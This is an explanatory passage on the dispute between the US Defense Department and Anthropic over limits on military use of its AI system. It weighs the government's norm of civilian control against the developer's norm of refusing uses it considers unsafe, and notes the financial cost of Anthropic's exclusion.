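The penalty either enforced a norm or punished a company for keeping one, depending on which norm takes priority. The government was defending the norm that elected leaders, not companies, decide how to use the military within the law. Anthropic was defending the norm that a developer should not supply a system for uses it considers unsafe or undemocratic. Many people accept both. The department could have upheld its norm by switching suppliers, which Amodei had offered to help with, without trying to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor.

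The penalty did not make Anthropic give up its two limits. The company says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has confirmed that figure. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion, so it could evidently survive the loss. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts might have given in. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns.
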